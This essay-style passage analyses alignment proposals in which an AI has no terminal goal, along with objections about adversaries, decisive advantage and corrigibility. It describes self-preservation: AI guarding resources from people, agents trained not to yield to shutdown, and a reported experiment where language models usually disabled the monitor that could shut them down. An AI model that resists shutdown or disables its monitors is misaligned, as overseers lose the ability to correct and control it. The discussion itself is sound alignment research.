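Wentworth gives a reason for optimism that doesn't require the parent to be stronger. In a 2026 exchange with Byrnes, he supposed that a general intelligence works by handing subproblems to copies of one general-purpose module. Each copy is as clever as the one that called it, but it could often achieve its subgoal better by taking over the others. For example, if someone wants to look nice tonight and their sweater is wet, the module for drying the sweater would do better if the rest of the mind also thought only about drying. A mind whose modules did this couldn't solve complicated problems, so Wentworth expects any strong general intelligence to have found a way to prevent it.

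Byrnes thought the modules were less separate than that. In his view, someone drying a sweater remembers why they are doing it, just as someone studying one corner of a large painting is still somewhat aware of the rest. Wentworth replied that people often get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said that they notice the failure later and learn from it.

Another participant observed that someone who needs to buy food might set a reminder, but wouldn't make themselves vomit to get hungrier and buy more. Even while concentrating on the shopping, people seem to respect their other goals.

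These examples suggest that a part can be as clever as its parent without trying to defeat it. They don't show how to build such a part, and Wentworth called his own argument "frustratingly non-constructive". The shopper's wish to stay healthy is already in the same head as the plan to buy food, an advantage that a human supervising an AI lacks. Byrnes suggests having an AI keep its supervisor's wishes at the back of its mind in the same way. But somebody would have to put those wishes there, and they would have to remain as the AI grew more capable.

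### Dropping the terminal goal

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell propose avoiding the problem by having no terminal goal, an idea they call "all the way up". A mind already has to handle subgoals that must not obstruct other subgoals, so they ask why it should have a different kind of goal at the top.

In Wentworth and Lorell's restaurant example, a chef who leaves the plates, counters and money available will rarely obstruct anyone, even someone with a different final goal. They want an AI that treats the whole world this way, behaves predictably and makes it easy to find out what it is doing. They suggest working out the limits mathematically for simple classes of problems, and training systems alongside copies of themselves to see what happens.

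If this worked, the AI's strength would matter much less. Its good behaviour wouldn't depend on anyone being able to stop it.

But it isn't obvious what such an agent would do. One commenter asked what it would be optimising for. Another suggested drawing each goal as a point, with an arrow to the goal it serves. A terminal goal is a point with no arrow leaving it, so a finite mind without terminal goals has to contain loops. In the simplest case, it wants A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A. Someone playing a video game might kill monsters to gain experience and gain experience to get better at killing monsters, though the commenter suspected a human player also has some basic desire for achievement.

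A loop would remove one of the best features of instrumental goals, which is that they can be dropped once they no longer serve a purpose. In Yudkowsky's example, the person put down the car keys once the chocolate was gone, because the keys had no other purpose. In a loop, each goal always has the other as its purpose, so news from outside could end the loop only by showing that A no longer leads to B.

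Harms predicted that an agent with only instrumental goals would be relatively easy to make and would turn the universe into batteries (or black holes), computers and robots. That looks very much like a loop in which robots build the batteries that power them. He didn't see why such an agent would respect agents with other terminal goals.

### Whose subgoals count

Wentworth replied that the constraints would forbid the agent from doing this wherever it interfered with the subgoals of a wide variety of final goals. The agent might still build a great deal, but it would keep the batteries and robots available for others to use.

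This answers the prediction as Harms stated it, because an agent that locked up all the energy would obstruct almost everyone and so break its own rules. But the reply covers only what many different goals have in common. Suppose there are 100 possible final goals, and all 100 need energy but only 5 need oxygen in the air. An agent that protects what most goals need will be careful with the energy, but it may treat the oxygen as merely a cause of rust in robots.

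Lucius Bushnaq made this point in the comments, noting that the chefs' constraints do little to keep the restaurant's kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Another commenter was camping with friends when one of them played loud dance music in the middle of the night. The friends saw no problem because nobody was around for hundreds of metres, but the commenter kept thinking of the squirrels and pigeons asleep in the trees. The music obstructed only the plans of animals, which the friends hadn't considered.

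Bushnaq still thought the idea might be useful. Designers couldn't leave the top-level goal completely unspecified, but they might be able to aim for a broad range of acceptable goals instead of one exact target. This is the most promising version of the proposal. If designers can make an AI care even roughly about people, the limits on its subgoals might protect many things that people need but nobody remembered to list. However, this version abandons the original plan, because the AI now cares about something for its own sake.

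Arbital's entry on a related question, *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, suggests that removing the top goal wouldn't simplify much. It describes a long chain of subgoals in which the twenty-fifth already has to avoid damaging all the goals above it, so on this view its limits already contain most of what those goals require. Most of the thinking goes into practical problems, such as how to build a factory, and very little into checking the result against the particular top goal.

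Another suggestion, which a commenter offered as a very quick idea, was to have the agent multiply the scores of many possible goals instead of adding them. If one plan gives two goals scores of 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 5, adding favours the first plan by 11 to 10, while multiplying favours the second by 25 to 10. A plan that reduced any goal's score to zero would score zero overall. Multiplying would protect minorities better than Wentworth's rule about a wide variety of goals, but only those whose goals are on the list, and someone would still have to decide whether to include the cockroaches' goals.

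Harms also asked whether he could spend the AI's money. He suspected that an AI learning to get things done would learn to guard its resources from the "pesky monkeys" around it. Someone objected that money is an unusual subgoal, so the question became whether people could use the AI's matter and energy. The reply was that people generally couldn't, because the AI would be using those resources for whatever they had asked it to do, but that they could presumably turn down the AI's intensity.

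That answer reintroduces the parent, because it involves somebody who has asked for something and somebody who can turn the AI down. Harms had complained that the restaurant had no owner, but it has one again as soon as people want something the AI is using. He also noted that forward-checking needs a terminal goal to check against, so an agent without one has to rely entirely on its constraints when it considers an unusual plan.

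### Adversaries and decisive advantage

The LessWrong user tailcalled liked the argument about instrumental goals and thought it resolved the worry about mesa-optimisers. But tailcalled didn't think it made AI safe, because the argument "completely breaks down" in law enforcement and warfare. A chef leaves the counters clear because the other chefs' success helps the restaurant, a reason that doesn't apply to a soldier deciding whether to destroy the enemy's bridges.

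Someone replied that even an agent fighting an adversary has no reason to cause unnecessary side effects. tailcalled answered that powerful weapons rarely harm only their targets. The world wars wrecked Europe, and the immune system puts the body under a lot of stress when it fights an infection. An adversary will also try to drain an agent's resources, which leaves less for anyone else.

tailcalled's most relevant point concerns shutdown. There is an argument that an agent which achieves its goals in every environment must also stop people who want to shut it down. Equivalently, an agent either lets people shut it down or achieves its goals in every environment, but not both. A corrigible agent has to fail at its task wherever the right person wants it to stop. That is easy to accept in a friendly kitchen. But people who need an AI to work despite hostile interference will train it not to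 give up, and it then has to distinguish its parent's order from an enemy's trick.

Another participant thought this mattered less if people used such AIs mainly for alignment research, which faces little opposition. That seems right for such research and for many other peaceful jobs. But people can't always choose whether a job has adversaries. When someone proposed using AI to help humanity coordinate, the reply was that governance needs law enforcement and defence.

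Another commenter argued that the whole approach fails once any agent has a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly a lead so large that nobody else can stop it. The commenter thought that nobody else's goals could constrain such an agent. Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes.

This objection doesn't hold if the constraints are part of what the agent wants. Wentworth and Lorell's chef leaves the eggs alone because the other chefs' subgoals help the restaurant, not out of fear. A better objection is that those subgoals may stop helping the restaurant when one chef becomes much better than the rest. Suppose the kitchen has 4 metres of counter, and the best chef makes 10 dishes an hour per metre while the others make 3. If the best chef has half the counter and the others share the rest, the restaurant gets 26 dishes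 an hour. If the best chef takes all of it, the restaurant gets 40. Taking the whole counter then serves the shared goal, though it leaves the other chefs nowhere to work.

One could tell the best chef to always leave 2 metres free. That rule would hold whatever the difference in skill, but only if the chef followed it even when it no longer helped the restaurant, which would make following it a terminal goal. Merton's officials, who valued the rules for their own sake, would be much safer colleagues here than a chef who always kept the rules' purpose in mind.

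So Wentworth's reply succeeds against the prediction about batteries, but the proposal still needs a terminal goal to determine whose subgoals count and to keep them counting when the agent no longer benefits. Potham and Harms make deference that goal, so that an agent would try to preserve itself only to maintain its principal's control. In theory, this would hold however strong the agent became. In practice, it depends on p, the chance that training has produced some other goal that has looked the same so far.

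### Interruption in current models

In Hudson's 2026 experiment on interruption that conflicts with a task, language models usually disabled the monitor that could shut them down, but almost never did so when their instructions described the transformed goal. Since a change of wording removed most of the resistance, the models may have no firm attachment to continuing. Or they may accept interruption only as long as their instructions favour it. We can't tell from the experiment which is right, and it didn't test a model much more capable than its supervisors.
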